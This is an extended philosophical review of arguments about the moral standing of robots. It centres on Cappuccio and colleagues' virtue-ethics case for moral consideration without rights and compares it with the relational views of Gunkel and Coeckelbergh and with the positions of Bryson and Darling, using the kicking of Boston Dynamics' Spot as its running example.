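# Massimiliano Cappuccio on robot rights and moral patiency

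## Cappuccio's argument: moral consideration without rights

In February 2015 Boston Dynamics, a robotics company then owned by Google, released a video of Spot, a 160-pound four-legged robot. A man kicks Spot as it trots along a corridor, and it regains its balance, the ability the company wanted to show. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) described several employees smiling as they kicked the robot, and quoted a Reddit user who knew that Spot was not sentient but still expected "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it. Spot seems to cower at one moment, which The Independent's *Robot dog* attributed to projection and to the mechanisms that keep the robot upright. Viewers were angry anyway, as Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) recount in *I saw it on YouTube!*, and the animal-rights group PETA remarked that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence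 inappropriate".

Spot felt nothing, so what, if anything, did the man do wrong? In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) considers two answers and finds both weak. The first is that kicking a robot may damage someone's property. But so does kicking a bicycle, and property damage cannot explain why people feel disturbed when an owner abuses his own robot. The second is that kicking a robot may upset onlookers. That is a reason to refrain, though a weak one, since some people get upset at perfectly good actions.

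In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue that robots have no rights, but that people should still treat some of them with moral consideration because the way people treat these machines shapes human character. Massimiliano Cappuccio is a philosopher of cognition and technology and, according to UNSW's *Dr Max Cappuccio*, a research fellow at the university's Canberra campus. When the paper came out, Anco Peeters was at the University of Wollongong and William McDonald was at the United Arab Emirates University. Cappuccio (2025) returns to the question of how robots can help people improve themselves in his doctoral thesis in computer science, *The Role of Embodiment in Human-Robot Interaction*.

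### Moral patients, rights and Kant's dog

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, while a moral patient can be treated rightly or wrongly. A newborn baby is a patient years before it is an agent. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, distinguishes whether a robot *can* be a patient, which depends on its capacities, from whether it *should* be one, which depends on whether people have a direct or indirect obligation to take it into account.

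Moral consideration means any moral weight people give to how they treat a thing. A right is more demanding because it is an entitlement that belongs to its holder. A war memorial has no rights, yet most people think it wrong to spit on one. Its moral standing is indirect because it depends on the people who deal with the memorial. Standing is direct if it depends on the thing itself, as when someone says that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog.

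Immanuel Kant gave the best-known indirect argument in his lectures on ethics in the 1780s. He considers a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer work for him. Kant thinks the man breaks no duty to the dog, because it cannot judge, but damages his own humanity. He says a person who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*). In the *Lectures on Ethics*, he also grants that scientists who experiment on living animals act cruelly, but he thinks their aim justifies it, while cruelty for sport has no justification.

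The usual objection to this argument is that it ignores the wrong done to the victim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who sets a cat on fire wrongs the cat, whatever he does to his own humanity. This objection doesn't apply to a robot that feels nothing, so Kant's reasoning arguably fits a robot like Spot better than it fits a dog. Flattery notes in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* that a number of technology ethicists have already applied the argument to humanlike and animal-like robots.

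### The argument

Cappuccio and colleagues begin by ruling out rights for robots, which requires them to answer two approaches that could support such rights. On the properties approach, moral standing depends on a thing's internal properties, such as whether it can suffer. They write that nothing in current science suggests that even the most complex service robots are minimally sentient or have motivations and preferences of their own. Nor does anyone have the tools to tell when a future robot would. The relational approach avoids this difficulty by holding that moral standing arises in social relations. Its defenders point out that the law in some places already extends forms of personal rights to corporations and parts of ecosystems.

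Cappuccio and his co-authors accept much of the relational approach and describe their own argument as relational, but they deny that it leads to rights. In their view, rights imply dignity and a special status, and people can have emotionally intense interactions with a robot without attributing either to it. Using a test from Sparrow's earlier work, they ask whether anyone would put the preservation of a robot ahead of the rights of a human being. They answer that in present society humans come first and people class robots as tools.

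This is probably the weakest part of the paper. Most people would also rescue a stranger before a dog, but few of them conclude that dogs have no rights at all. The test counts against equal rights for robots but leaves open whether they could have lesser ones. It also depends on current attitudes, so if rights do come from social practice, a change in that practice could give robots rights. The rest of the paper's case does not depend on this test, and a believer in robot rights could accept nearly all of what follows.

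The authors then draw on virtue ethics, the tradition that judges conduct by the character traits it expresses and builds. They assume that any modern version of the tradition would endorse compassion, empathy and respect as virtues. They argue that abusing a robot reveals a defect already present in the abuser's character and strengthens it, both in him and possibly in others who follow his example.

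The two charges need different evidence. Showing that an act expresses a bad attitude requires no prediction. Sparrow imagines someone who treats "male" robots well and "female" robots badly, a pattern that looks sexist whatever that person goes on to do. The charge that abuse strengthens a vice is a causal claim, so a critic can ask for data. It does not strictly require carry-over, meaning that how a person treats robots affects how that person treats people or animals. Cappuccio and colleagues describe indulging one's bad inclinations on a robot as a form of self-harm, so a man who grew crueller in private but never mistreated a person or animal would still have harmed himself. But the abuse does have to strengthen the vice, and they concede that systematic long-term studies of people living with robots do not yet exist.

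Cappuccio and his co-authors argue that a habit of cruelty can take hold even in someone who knows he is kicking a machine, because most of moral character works below the level of explicit belief. People feel and respond out of habit before they reflect, and practising these habits does more to form character than holding a correct opinion about what robots are. The paper's title refers to Dolores, a robot in the television series *Westworld* who looks and behaves exactly like a woman. Anyone dealing with her would react spontaneously as he would to a human being, and would exercise the same habits, whether or not he knew what she was. The co-authors think a cruder robot would have the same effect if it drew out roughly similar reactions.

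Some laboratory evidence supports the part about reactions. Küster and colleagues describe an experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they looked at pictures of painful events, such as a knife cutting a finger, happening to humans and to robots. The participants empathised with the robot in much the same way as with the human. The same review covers a study modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people under instruction were less inhibited about harming a robot than about harming a person. Knowing that the target is a machine evidently makes people more willing to harm it, even if it does not stop them empathising. Neither experiment followed anyone long enough to see a habit form.

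Cappuccio and colleagues say that dealings with robots may involve obligations, though not necessarily obligations *towards* the robots. That puts Spot in much the same position as Kant's dog. But in reply to objections that the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh raised in 2010, they insist that the moral weight comes from the relationship and does not presuppose human superiority. They still call social robots moral patients. This will seem odd to readers who use that term only for beings who can be wronged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "morally considerable", but the label fits in the wider sense, which covers anything that can be treated rightly or wrongly.

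Nothing in the argument so far applies only to robots. People swear at cars and slam toasters, and nobody worries about their character. To explain the difference, Cappuccio and his co-authors use recognition theory, whose best-known modern version is the philosopher Axel Honneth's. In recognition, two parties treat each other as social partners, and the theory holds that this shapes how each sees itself. A man comes to think of himself as a father or an employee partly because other people respond to him as one. They confirm the role and tell him which of his traits to keep.

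A car gives its driver power but no confirmation of this kind. A social robot is built to interact with people as a companion, helper or partner would. Its designers calibrate its expressions and replies so that people read them as social, and it appears to notice and value its user. This appearance depends on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human feelings, aims or thoughts in things that may have none. Cappuccio and colleagues treat that tendency as a precondition of their whole argument, because if people did not anthropomorphise robots, they would hardly perceive the abuse as abuse, and no vice would develop from it.

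This separates a companion robot from a toaster well enough, but it sets out a scale more than a boundary. Cappuccio and his co-authors say that people can anthropomorphize almost any object and that a robot need not look human. Alongside social robots, they discuss Siri and Alexa, which have no humanlike body. A car is some way along the same scale if its driver has named it and pleads with it on cold mornings. Where a machine falls therefore depends partly on who is using it.

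Cappuccio and his co-authors accept that robots do not recognise anybody, which is a difficulty for an argument that appeals to recognition. They describe what people have with robots as pseudo-recognition, in which the human responds socially and the robot only simulates a response. Cappuccio had been working on this mismatch for some time. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, circulated by Valaris (2017) in *Massimiliano Cappuccio at UNSW, 8 August*, he wrote that developers expect sociality to come out of reciprocity and the possibility of mutual recognition. The 2019 argument does not require mutual recognition. The user's feelings are real even though the robot's are not, and repeating real feelings builds a disposition, much as a trainee pilot develops real reflexes in a simulator.

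The comparison also shows where the argument is open to objection. Simulators train pilots because the simulated cockpit matches the real one and because trainees intend to use the skill later. A person who kicks a robot might keep that behavior separate from how they treat people. One could expect this of anyone with practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the ability to see what a situation calls for and act on it well, but Cappuccio and his co-authors deny that such wisdom operates apart from a person's feelings and habits.

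Cappuccio and colleagues think the corruption would usually begin with a sense of entitlement. A social robot gives its owner complete control over something that seems intelligent and independent, and its loyal manner encourages him to see himself as a master. People in positions of authority are normally expected to be competent, responsible and publicly accountable, but the robot's owner gets his position simply by being human, however unworthy or unprepared he is. The robot never questions his orders, and its makers may have programmed it to ignore rudeness that a human subordinate would at least notice. Over time, Cappuccio and colleagues suggest, the owner comes to expect others to serve and cherish him without challenging him. His inhibitions and empathy wear down, and in the worst case he starts to excuse or repeat the same behaviour with living creatures.

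Kant describes something similar in children. He says in the *Lectures on Ethics* that "a child accustomed to command in the home grows up dictatorial" and then meets resistance it has never learned to handle. A household robot could put an adult in that child's position, without the siblings and neighbours who normally push back.

This moves the argument well beyond kicking. If entitlement is the main danger, the daily experience of perfect obedience does the damage, and even an owner who says please and never kicks the robot is exposed to it. Violence would be a late symptom. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it operates, and the authors themselves call the evidence sparse. They rely on a description of how recognition works between people, and on the worries of educators and journalists that voice assistants make children spoiled and encourage sexist attitudes in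 adults.

### The worker, the child and Spot

Cappuccio and colleagues test their account on two cases. A worker's job is to dismantle obsolete social robots, or to check the stability of new prototypes by kicking them hard as they walk. The job becomes routine, and he gets used to seeing the robots as machines even though they behave like living things. Cappuccio and colleagues do not blame him for declining to empathise, because he never had a social relationship with these robots and his task requires him not to develop one.

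In the other case, parents ask a child to say goodbye to a robot dog that the family can no longer afford to maintain. Here the child already has a relationship with the robot. The authors advise the parents to handle the separation carefully, spare the child its most dramatic parts, and perhaps hold a funeral. The child can learn from the loss much as they would from the death of a living pet. Moral consideration here means respecting a compassionate attachment that has already formed. It does not require keeping the robot running, since the family gives it up either way.

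The child's case is persuasive, but the worker's is less secure because of the authors' own premises. A few paragraphs earlier, they warn that people who train themselves out of anthropomorphising may lose some empathy and emotional intelligence. The worker appears to be training himself in this way eight hours a day. Kant also excused cruelty that served a purpose, but he did not think the purpose protected anyone's character. He told his students that England kept butchers and doctors off juries because their work had hardened them. The authors could reply that the worker loses nothing because he has no bond to suppress. That holds only if he felt nothing to begin with, and the reactions to the Spot video suggest that many people feel something the first time they see the robot kicked.

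Spot's case is close to the worker's. The men in the video were company employees who kicked a prototype to show that it could stay on its feet. No one related to it as a companion. By the authors' standard, the kick itself is not blameworthy.

Two details complicate this. First, the employees smiled, as CNNMoney noted. If they were pleased that the robot stayed up, the smiles are innocent, but if they enjoyed the kicking, the smiles express something the job did not require. A virtue ethicist would have to know which it was, and the footage does not show that. Second, the company published the video. Cappuccio and his co-authors object to abuse partly because it sets an example, and millions of people online see a man kicking something that moves like a dog, without seeing the test protocol that excuses him. The Reddit user's twinge of guilt is the kind of compassionate response that the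 authors advise people not to suppress.

The verdict is different if the man owns a robot dog that greets him at the door, and he kicks it every evening because work went badly. The full argument applies to him because he has a pseudo-social relationship with the robot, repeats the act, and enjoys a power over it that nobody will ever hold him accountable for. Sparrow reports an intermediate case, in which a young woman kicked a robot dog in the head on a Saturday night out in Brisbane. One kick hardly forms a character, and she had no bond with the robot, so the only remaining objection is that the kick expressed something bad. Even that is doubtful, since Sparrow suggests that some hostility towards robots in public spaces may be a sign of a healthy democracy, because police and armies use such machines to watch people.

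### Advice in place of bans

This dependence on circumstances is deliberate, because Cappuccio and colleagues hold that no rule could settle in advance when destroying a social robot is vicious. They instead propose comparative judgements based on how vivid and deep the interaction is, how closely it resembles dealings between people, and what habits it is likely to reinforce. In their hardest example, a man who collects sex robots to brutalise them almost certainly has a vicious character, but a man who does the same things in a supervised therapeutic programme to overcome violent tendencies should be judged differently.

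They recommend that makers and programmers consider the account when designing robots, and that employers and public officials develop codes of conduct and standards of etiquette for dealing with them. Because they expect good examples to move people more than prohibitions do, they also want film-makers, scriptwriters and teachers to think about how they portray relationships between people and robots. All of this is voluntary and relies on professional decency and self-regulation.

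The design advice has since become more concrete. UNSW's *To the future* describes a later project by Cappuccio and other colleagues called virtuous robotics, which treats dealings with robots as an opportunity for people to improve themselves. One example is a child-sized robot for children with autism that says "that hurts" when hit and "that feels good" when touched gently. This directly addresses the entitlement problem, because the robot no longer stays silent when mistreated. But it does so by simulating more feeling, which intensifies the paradox the authors identify, that people go on treating humanlike robots as tools.

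The authors doubt that bans would make people more virtuous. Vicious uses of robots are too varied for any list of prohibitions to cover, and even a complete list might be useless, because people acquire virtue through a personal drive to improve or admiration for someone they want to resemble. A law can stop a man from kicking his robot without making him kinder. The authors also decline to censor what adults freely do with their robots in private, including acts the authors consider questionable and possibly corrupting.

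They allow friends or counsellors to advise and admonish a person who mistreats robots, and they accept that some cases might call for a penalty. They leave undecided what should happen if he ignores the advice and carries on. This gap is awkward, because an owner made imperious by years of robots' obedience is the person least likely to listen.

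## Gunkel and Coeckelbergh: moral standing from relations

Cappuccio and colleagues build on a relational approach developed by two philosophers, David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University and Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna. Both think that the usual way of deciding what counts morally starts in the wrong place. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, lay out that usual way in three steps:

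1. Some property, such as sentience, is enough to give a thing a certain moral status.
2. This particular thing has the property.
3. So it has the status.

Anyone who wants to exclude Spot from moral standing has to start from the stronger claim that nothing *without* the property has any standing, because a property can be sufficient for standing without being necessary for it.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh doubt that anyone can be sure of the first two steps. Philosophers disagree about which property matters, and Coeckelbergh (2018) adds in *Why Care About Robots?* that people have often been wrong about this, as when they gave no standing to slaves or animals. It is also hard to establish that a given thing has the property, because nobody can observe another creature's mind directly, and scientists keep discovering new facts about fish and plants. Coeckelbergh objects more fundamentally that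 someone who reasons this way looks at an animal or a robot from a distance, reduces it to a few relevant traits, and ignores the situation in which people meet it.

These doubts are stronger for an octopus than for Spot, because engineers designed every part of Spot. Scepticism alone gives no reason to treat Spot differently from a bicycle, since a determined sceptic could say that certainty is impossible about either.

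Gunkel and Coeckelbergh therefore also need a positive claim. In their view, when people meet something, they first respond to it as a "who" or a "what", and only afterwards find in it the properties that seem to justify the response. Industrial farmers class pigs as raw material and a family gives its dog a name without first comparing the minds of pigs and dogs.

This reversal combines a psychological claim with an ethical one. The psychological claim, that people usually respond first and reason later, is plausible. Most of the criticism concerns the ethical claim, that moral standing itself depends on how people relate to a thing.

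### Where the two authors differ

Gunkel starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's face makes a demand on me before I know anything about them. Levinas had human faces in mind, but Gunkel argues that animals, robots and other artefacts may confront people in the same way, and that nobody should rule this out in advance.

This doesn't commit him to robot rights. In *Robot Rights* (2018) he separates the question of whether robots *can* have rights from the question of whether they *should*, and he draws on David Hume's point that facts alone never settle what ought to be done. The two questions give four combinations:

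- Robots cannot have rights, so they should not have them.
- Robots can have rights, so they should have them.
- Robots can have rights but should not have them. Gunkel puts the computer scientist Joanna Bryson here.
- Robots cannot have rights but should have them anyway. Here he puts the robotics researcher Kate Darling, who wants legal protection for some robots.

Gunkel finds difficulties in all four positions and turns to Levinas for another way to frame the question. Cappuccio and his co-authors would fall under the first position, since they deny both that robots qualify for rights and that people should grant them. But their reasons for treating robots well are closer to Darling's. The grid leaves out much of their view because it covers only rights.

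Coeckelbergh is more interested in what makes people ascribe moral standing to machines than in whether machines have it. He argues that language, social relations and technology have already shaped people's answer before they ask whether a machine has standing. For example, Boston Dynamics gave its robot a dog's name, and journalists called it a puppy. A headline about a stability test on a quadruped prototype would probably have upset fewer people. More recently, Coeckelbergh has argued that declaring a moral status helps to create it, much as a registrar's declaration makes a couple married.

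The two also differ about robots themselves. Gunkel leaves open whether a robot could have a claim on people. Coeckelbergh has written that he personally does not see how robots could have any direct moral standing, though he tries to keep his arguments neutral on the point.

### Coeckelbergh's objections to virtue ethics

In 2010 Coeckelbergh considered virtue ethics as a basis for giving robots moral consideration and found it inadequate. He raised three objections, which Cappuccio and colleagues address in turn. One concerns how to apply virtue ethics, which can tell people to be compassionate but not which things deserve compassion or what compassion would involve. Another concerns justification, because it is unclear why social robots should benefit when other advanced machines do not.

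The remaining objection is that virtue ethics would give robots only indirect moral importance. Coeckelbergh expected a virtue ethicist, when pressed for reasons, to fall back on an account of human nature like Aristotle's, which puts rational animals at the top. A robot would then matter only as a reflection of human excellence.

Cappuccio and his co-authors appeal to recognition to answer the objections about application and justification. This is reasonable, even though the boundary between social robots and other machines is blurred. It also fits Coeckelbergh's position better than one might expect, since he lets a thing's properties count *as they appear to people* in a particular relationship.

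They answer the objection about indirectness by denying that virtue must centre on humans. On their "ecocentric" reading, a virtuous agent lives in responsible balance with everything around it. The agent may imitate a role model that isn't human, and its compassion extends to things whether natural or artificial, sentient or inanimate.

That deals with human arrogance but hardly addresses indirectness. Coeckelbergh also complained in 2010 that a person might develop all the compassion he needs by caring for a single pet robot and have no reason to care about other robots. He thought the reason for treating a thing well should lie at least partly in the thing itself. An ecocentric ethic can meet this demand for a forest, which can thrive or decline. It is much harder to say what thriving would mean for Spot, beyond being in working order. Cappuccio and his co-authors don't claim that mistreatment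 is bad for the robot.

The ecocentric reading is also hard to reconcile with the appeal that Cappuccio and his co-authors make to recognition. If compassion extends to inanimate things in general, social robots no longer look special. Cappuccio and his co-authors say that people have no reason to apply their virtues in the same way to everything, so they could reply that social robots call for more compassion than rocks do. But then recognition explains the difference, and the ecocentric reading adds little.

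Cappuccio and his coauthors give robots indirect moral standing, whatever they say about ecosystems. Their account can be relational, and count robots as moral patients, even if users owe the robots nothing. Suppose a woman promises her dying father to look after his piano. Her obligation arises from a relationship and concerns the piano, but she owes the piano nothing. Similarly, in Cappuccio's account, the user's obligations arise from a relationship with the robot, but the reason for them is the user's character.

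This would matter if engineers built a robot that could suffer, because the damage to the kicker's character would then be a poor explanation of why the kick was wrong.

### Coeckelbergh's later view

Coeckelbergh has since come much closer to the position he criticised. In 2018 he described the argument from virtue as "probably the strongest ethical argument for not mistreating robots". He still called the moral standing it gives robots "weak", because its defenders care about the human's virtue regardless of what happens to the robot.

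He later set out four conditions for indirect moral standing. Each is sufficient, so a robot needs to meet only one:

- Other people would see someone who did something bad to the robot as a bad person, or as a danger to humans.
- A user has a relationship with the robot, even a one-sided one, and has become attached to it.
- The robot takes part in play or work with people, and it is desirable or necessary that this continues.
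- Users seriously doubt whether the robot has moral standing.

Cappuccio could accept the conditions about character and attachment almost as they stand. The child who has to part with a robot dog is a clear case of attachment. The condition about shared work adds a consideration he leaves out, because it protects a care robot on the grounds that a patient needs it, regardless of anyone's character. The condition about doubt is a precaution. Coeckelbergh points out that people in Kant's time were confident that dogs did not count morally, and he thinks an owner who had doubts should have acted on them.

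The condition about character, oddly, depends on how other people see the person. Coeckelbergh intends this, because he thinks virtue is partly a matter of social judgement. But onlookers can be wrong, and if a crowd online decides that an engineer is a brute, his robot acquires some standing even if he is a gentle man doing his job. Cappuccio and his co-authors also let the community help decide which traits are virtues, but they look at the person's actual habits.

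Coeckelbergh allows that a robot's standing would be stronger the more fully it met the conditions, but he doesn't treat them as a formula. He thinks that asking "how much?" already distances people from the thing in front of them.

Coeckelbergh goes further in *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing* (2020) and develops his own virtue ethics. He cites Cappuccio's paper with approval but thinks existing accounts pay too little attention to the social side of virtue, to how virtue develops over time, and to the body. His main examples of such accounts are those of Sparrow and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who has written about the virtues people need to live well with technology.

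For the social side, Coeckelbergh draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argues that people learn virtues within practices. A practice is an established cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as medicine or chess. People learn those standards from others, including earlier generations of practitioners. Coeckelbergh concludes that vice can belong to a practice as well as to a person. He asks whether a child who kicks a robot learned to be violent at home, at school or at the football club. In the case of a person who abuses a sex robot, he looks at how men treat women in prostitution and in ordinary relationships.

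To account for time and the body, Coeckelbergh uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of habitus, the process by which people unintentionally absorb a social order into their tastes, skills and ways of moving. He compares the result to choreography without a single choreographer. A man who kicks a robot has learned a gesture, and to become less cruel he will have to learn to move differently as well as think differently. Coeckelbergh insists that this doesn't excuse the man, but it does mean that other people can make the change easier or harder.

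This criticism applies only partly to Cappuccio. He and his co-authors already describe moral habits as embodied and largely unreflective, and they describe entitlement as growing over years. They say less about the social side. Their account of corruption mostly concerns one owner and one robot, and they don't explain where the owner learned what a master is. Coeckelbergh's version would lead them to study the household and the workplace too, which fits their own proposals for codes of conduct and better examples in films.

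### Is the relational approach about us?

Gunkel has a more basic complaint about human-centred reasons for protecting robots. He wrote that Darling's proposal "remains thoroughly anthropocentric and instrumentalizes others", because what finally matters in it is how people see things. The same complaint applies to Cappuccio. He and his co-authors treat relationships with robots as opportunities to cultivate virtues and vices, which makes the robot a means of improving a person's character.

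They could reply that a compassionate person responds to the robot's apparent distress rather than thinking about his own character, and that someone who was gentle with it only to improve himself would not yet be compassionate. This is a good reply about motives, but the justification is still ultimately about the user. Gunkel's complaint, though, also assumes that there is an "other" for people to instrumentalise, and whether a robot like Spot is an "other" is in dispute.

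In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021), Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that Gunkel's own approach is human-centred, which is Gunkel's complaint about others. Sætra distinguishes the view that only humans matter, or matter most, from the view that humans are the source of whatever value other things have. He thinks relationalists escape the first view but keep the second, because a robot's standing depends entirely on how humans perceive and treat it. What happens inside the robot makes no difference, so the "relation" has only one side. Sætra doesn't think this is necessarily a fault, but he objects to presenting relationalism as an escape from human-centredness.

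The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do little to answer it. They list avoiding anthropocentric bias among the strengths of their approach, but they also write that moral status depends on how the other "stands in relationship to us". The objection applies less to Cappuccio because he says openly that the recognition is one-sided.

Sætra also argues that relationalists rely on properties without admitting it, since how people relate to a thing depends on what it is like. His example is Paro, a robot seal. If obligations require an actual relationship, a user has them towards her own Paro but not towards the identical one next door. If the potential for a relationship is enough, she has obligations towards every Paro, but they then depend on a property of the robot. Cappuccio and his co-authors must also choose between actual and potential relationships.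 They seem to choose actual ones, because they excuse the worker who never had a relationship with the robots he kicks.

Sætra's last worry is about absurd cases, since people form attachments to almost anything, including the volleyball in the film *Cast Away* and a child's security blanket. Somebody would have to decide which attachments count, and he sees no agreed way to do this.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they wanted only to change the role of properties, not to get rid of them. In their view, properties still matter as they appear to people within a relationship. They then reverse Sætra's charge by arguing that people who think they reason from properties are justifying responses they have already made, so the properties approach is an unacknowledged form of relationalism.

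This reply is more convincing as psychology than as ethics. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom they quote, agrees that people rarely work out a thing's properties before deciding how to treat it, but he still thinks that mental properties help determine which treatment is appropriate. If a team treats a robot as a tool for years and then finds good evidence that it feels pain, the team should change its behaviour because of that pain. Coeckelbergh's own remark about new discoveries in fish seems to rely on the same idea, since such discoveries would hardly matter if properties were morally irrelevant.

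Later relationalists also still consider properties. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, extend the relational approach to chatbots and companion apps. They propose that regulators assess the relationships these products create without first settling whether the products are conscious, but one of their four principles is "capability assessment".

Critics including Vincent Müller and Anna Puzio also object that the relational view leads to relativism. If standing depends on relationships and social context, the same robot could have moral standing in one place and not in another, and nobody could say who was mistaken. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that a lack of fixed standards doesn't mean that anything goes. People have to establish standards together and keep renewing them, and the status a community gives a thing is a social fact that no individual can simply reject.

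That rules out individual whim, but a whole community can be wrong, and a stable consensus that slaves do not count morally is also a social fact. Coeckelbergh's best answer is that communities learn from moral experience, as many have with dogs. But to call this learning rather than just change, he needs a reason to think the later view is better. The obvious reason is a property of dogs, their capacity to suffer.

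### What this means for Spot

On Gunkel's view, Spot's lack of feeling doesn't settle whether it has moral standing. The viewers who wrote "Poor Spot!" responded to it as a "who", while the man who kicked it treated it as a "what". Gunkel would want people to take responsibility for whichever response they make, but he offers no rule for deciding which was right.

Under Coeckelbergh's four conditions, Spot has at most a little moral standing. Nobody in the video had a companion's attachment to it, and few viewers seriously doubted that it was a machine. The shared work gives no reason to spare it either, since that work consisted of kicking it. The remaining condition concerns character, and viewers disagreed about whether the man had done anything bad.

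Coeckelbergh's practice-based account has more to offer. Cappuccio excuses the man because his job required the kick, but Coeckelbergh would also examine the practice that made kicking part of the job. Engineers can test a robot's balance by shoving it just as hard with a padded pole. The company chose to film a kick, which people learn to use as a gesture of contempt.

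## Darling, Danaher and Bryson: human feeling, robot behaviour and ownership

Companies sell social robots as companions, but buyers own them like any other appliance. Cappuccio and colleagues call the resulting tension the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing robots paradox". A robot's appearance and behaviour encourage its user to bond with it as if it were a person, while everyone expects the user to treat it as a tool. They point out that owning an intelligent and autonomous agent and using it for one's own purposes is the definition of slavery. Better engineering makes the problem worse, because a robot that seems more independent also looks more like a slave.

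They suspect that robot servants might corrupt an owner even more than human slaves would. Human slaves should at least make their master feel questioned. A robot's owner knows from the start that there is nobody to wrong, so he feels no responsibility, but he still wants to enjoy being in charge.

"Paradox" may be too strong a word. A shepherd can love a sheepdog, own it and put it to work, which comes close to the same definition of slavery, yet few people think that herding corrupts shepherds. Kant even wrote in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that people should feel gratitude for the long service of a horse or dog. But a sheepdog gets tired and sometimes refuses to obey, so the shepherd has to take the dog into account. The owner of a perfectly obedient robot never has to do this, so the trouble seems to come more from the obedience than from the ownership.

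Cappuccio and his co-authors consider two solutions to the contradiction but leave it unresolved. The first is for designers to make robots less humanlike, so that users feel less for them. But a robot that looks after a child or an elderly person has to win their trust, and Cappuccio and his co-authors think this requires a closeness that such a design would prevent. The second is for users to learn to treat robots with more care. Some might then become too attached to get rid of a robot when they need to, and the contradiction could get worse, since affection is one side of it. Joanna Bryson defends a version of the first solution, and Kate Darling defends a version of the second.

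### Bryson: servants that nobody can wrong

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as "servants you own", by which she doesn't mean people you own. Navon (2021) reports in *The Virtuous Servant Owner* that Bryson later regretted her title, because she had assumed everyone would take it for granted that nobody can own a person.

Bryson starts from the fact that people decide what robots are like. A robot cannot be frustrated unless someone gives it goals it can't reach, and it cannot mind frustration unless someone programs it to. Designers can therefore avoid making robots that people owe anything to, and Bryson thinks they have a duty to do so. They should back up a robot's memory continuously, mass-produce its body, avoid a humanlike shape where possible, and let owners inspect its program. She also thinks nobody should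 ever hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a burning building. Bryson makes this a design requirement, whereas Cappuccio and his co-authors use much the same test to describe present attitudes.

In later work Bryson argued more generally that people make both their robots and their ethical systems, so no scientific discovery could settle whether robots are moral patients. A society could choose to count them as patients, and engineers might build robots that deserved it, but she thinks both would be mistakes. Part of her reason is the robots' own welfare, because their makers would have exposed them to suffering, or to competition with humans, when they could have built something else.

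This works only if designers can tell which machines suffer. In *Artificial consciousness emotions dreaming and ethics*, Bryson is fairly confident that designers can avoid creating suffering. She is willing to say that some robots have consciousness, in the loose sense in which some have hands, but she thinks the kind of suffering animals experience is probably impossible to build. Anyone who shares Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's doubts about detecting other minds will find this less reassuring.

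Bryson also thinks that treating robots as persons harms people, partly by obscuring who is responsible. If an army can blame an autonomous weapon, its commanders escape blame. She also gives the example of an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi. She thinks legal personhood would make this worse, because a company could shift its liabilities onto a machine that no punishment would deter. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) extends the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. She writes that those that are hard to replicate are corporate infrastructure, "and corporations are also not people".

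Bryson also worries that people will spend their limited time and attention on machines instead of each other, though she allows that some isolated people may benefit from a bond with a robot. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) similarly argue in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* that, within AI ethics, interest in the rights of future machines draws attention away from the people existing systems harm, such as Black defendants whom a risk-assessment tool wrongly rated as dangerous. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) likewise calls it premature to devote important resources to the question.

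These arguments work better against robot rights than against Cappuccio's position. He and his co-authors leave all responsibility with humans, and a code of etiquette for robots would take few resources. But the argument about attention does apply to them, because they are reluctant to see people suppress their attachments.

Some worry that mistreating humanlike machines hardens people. Bryson thinks we can prevent this either by treating the machines as human or by making it plain that they are not, and she prefers the second. Under the British principles of robotics, which she helped write, robots should likewise not deceive people by their appearance, and owners should be able to find out how their robots work.

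Cappuccio would reply that knowing how a robot works does little to change how people habitually feel about it. So the disagreement is partly about psychology, and the answer probably depends on the robot. Bryson's approach looks promising for a laundry robot, which needs no face, but less so for a companion robot, which is useful only if its user stays fond of it.

But Bryson doubts that people should want such companions. She wonders whether they want a clever friend they can "ultimately boss around", which is very close to the temptation that worries Cappuccio. She calls this narcissism "probably mostly harmless" and objects mainly to the waste of a citizen's time. She offers no evidence for this judgement, and Cappuccio has little evidence of harm.

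On Bryson's view, Spot can be abused only in the way a car or piano can, by someone damaging it wastefully. The man in the corridor was testing a product, so he did nothing wrong. An owner who kicked his robot dog every evening would deserve about as much disapproval as one who took a sledgehammer to a rare car. Bryson would probably be more critical of whoever encouraged viewers to see Spot as a dog.

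### Darling: laws that follow feeling

Darling proposes limited legal protection for social robots, modelled on laws against cruelty to animals. She accepts that present robots are far less complex than animals, so she bases her case on human character and public feeling. She extends Kant's argument about character to robotic companions, in a passage that Coeckelbergh quotes. She also argues that societies tend to protect the animals that people care about, and that people are beginning to care about robots.

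Coeckelbergh describes two of Darling's studies. In a workshop, participants named and played with Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. Most hesitated when Darling then asked them to torture and kill it. Their hesitation is suggestive, but people may hesitate in front of a group for many reasons, including embarrassment.

The other study, an experiment with small toy robots called hexbugs, is more informative because it included a comparison. Participants watched a hexbug for a while and then had to smash it. Some were first told its personal name or a backstory that gave it lifelike qualities, and this made them hesitate significantly more, even though hexbugs don't look human. But hesitating is different from refusing, and it is only weak evidence that anyone thought smashing the robot was wrong.

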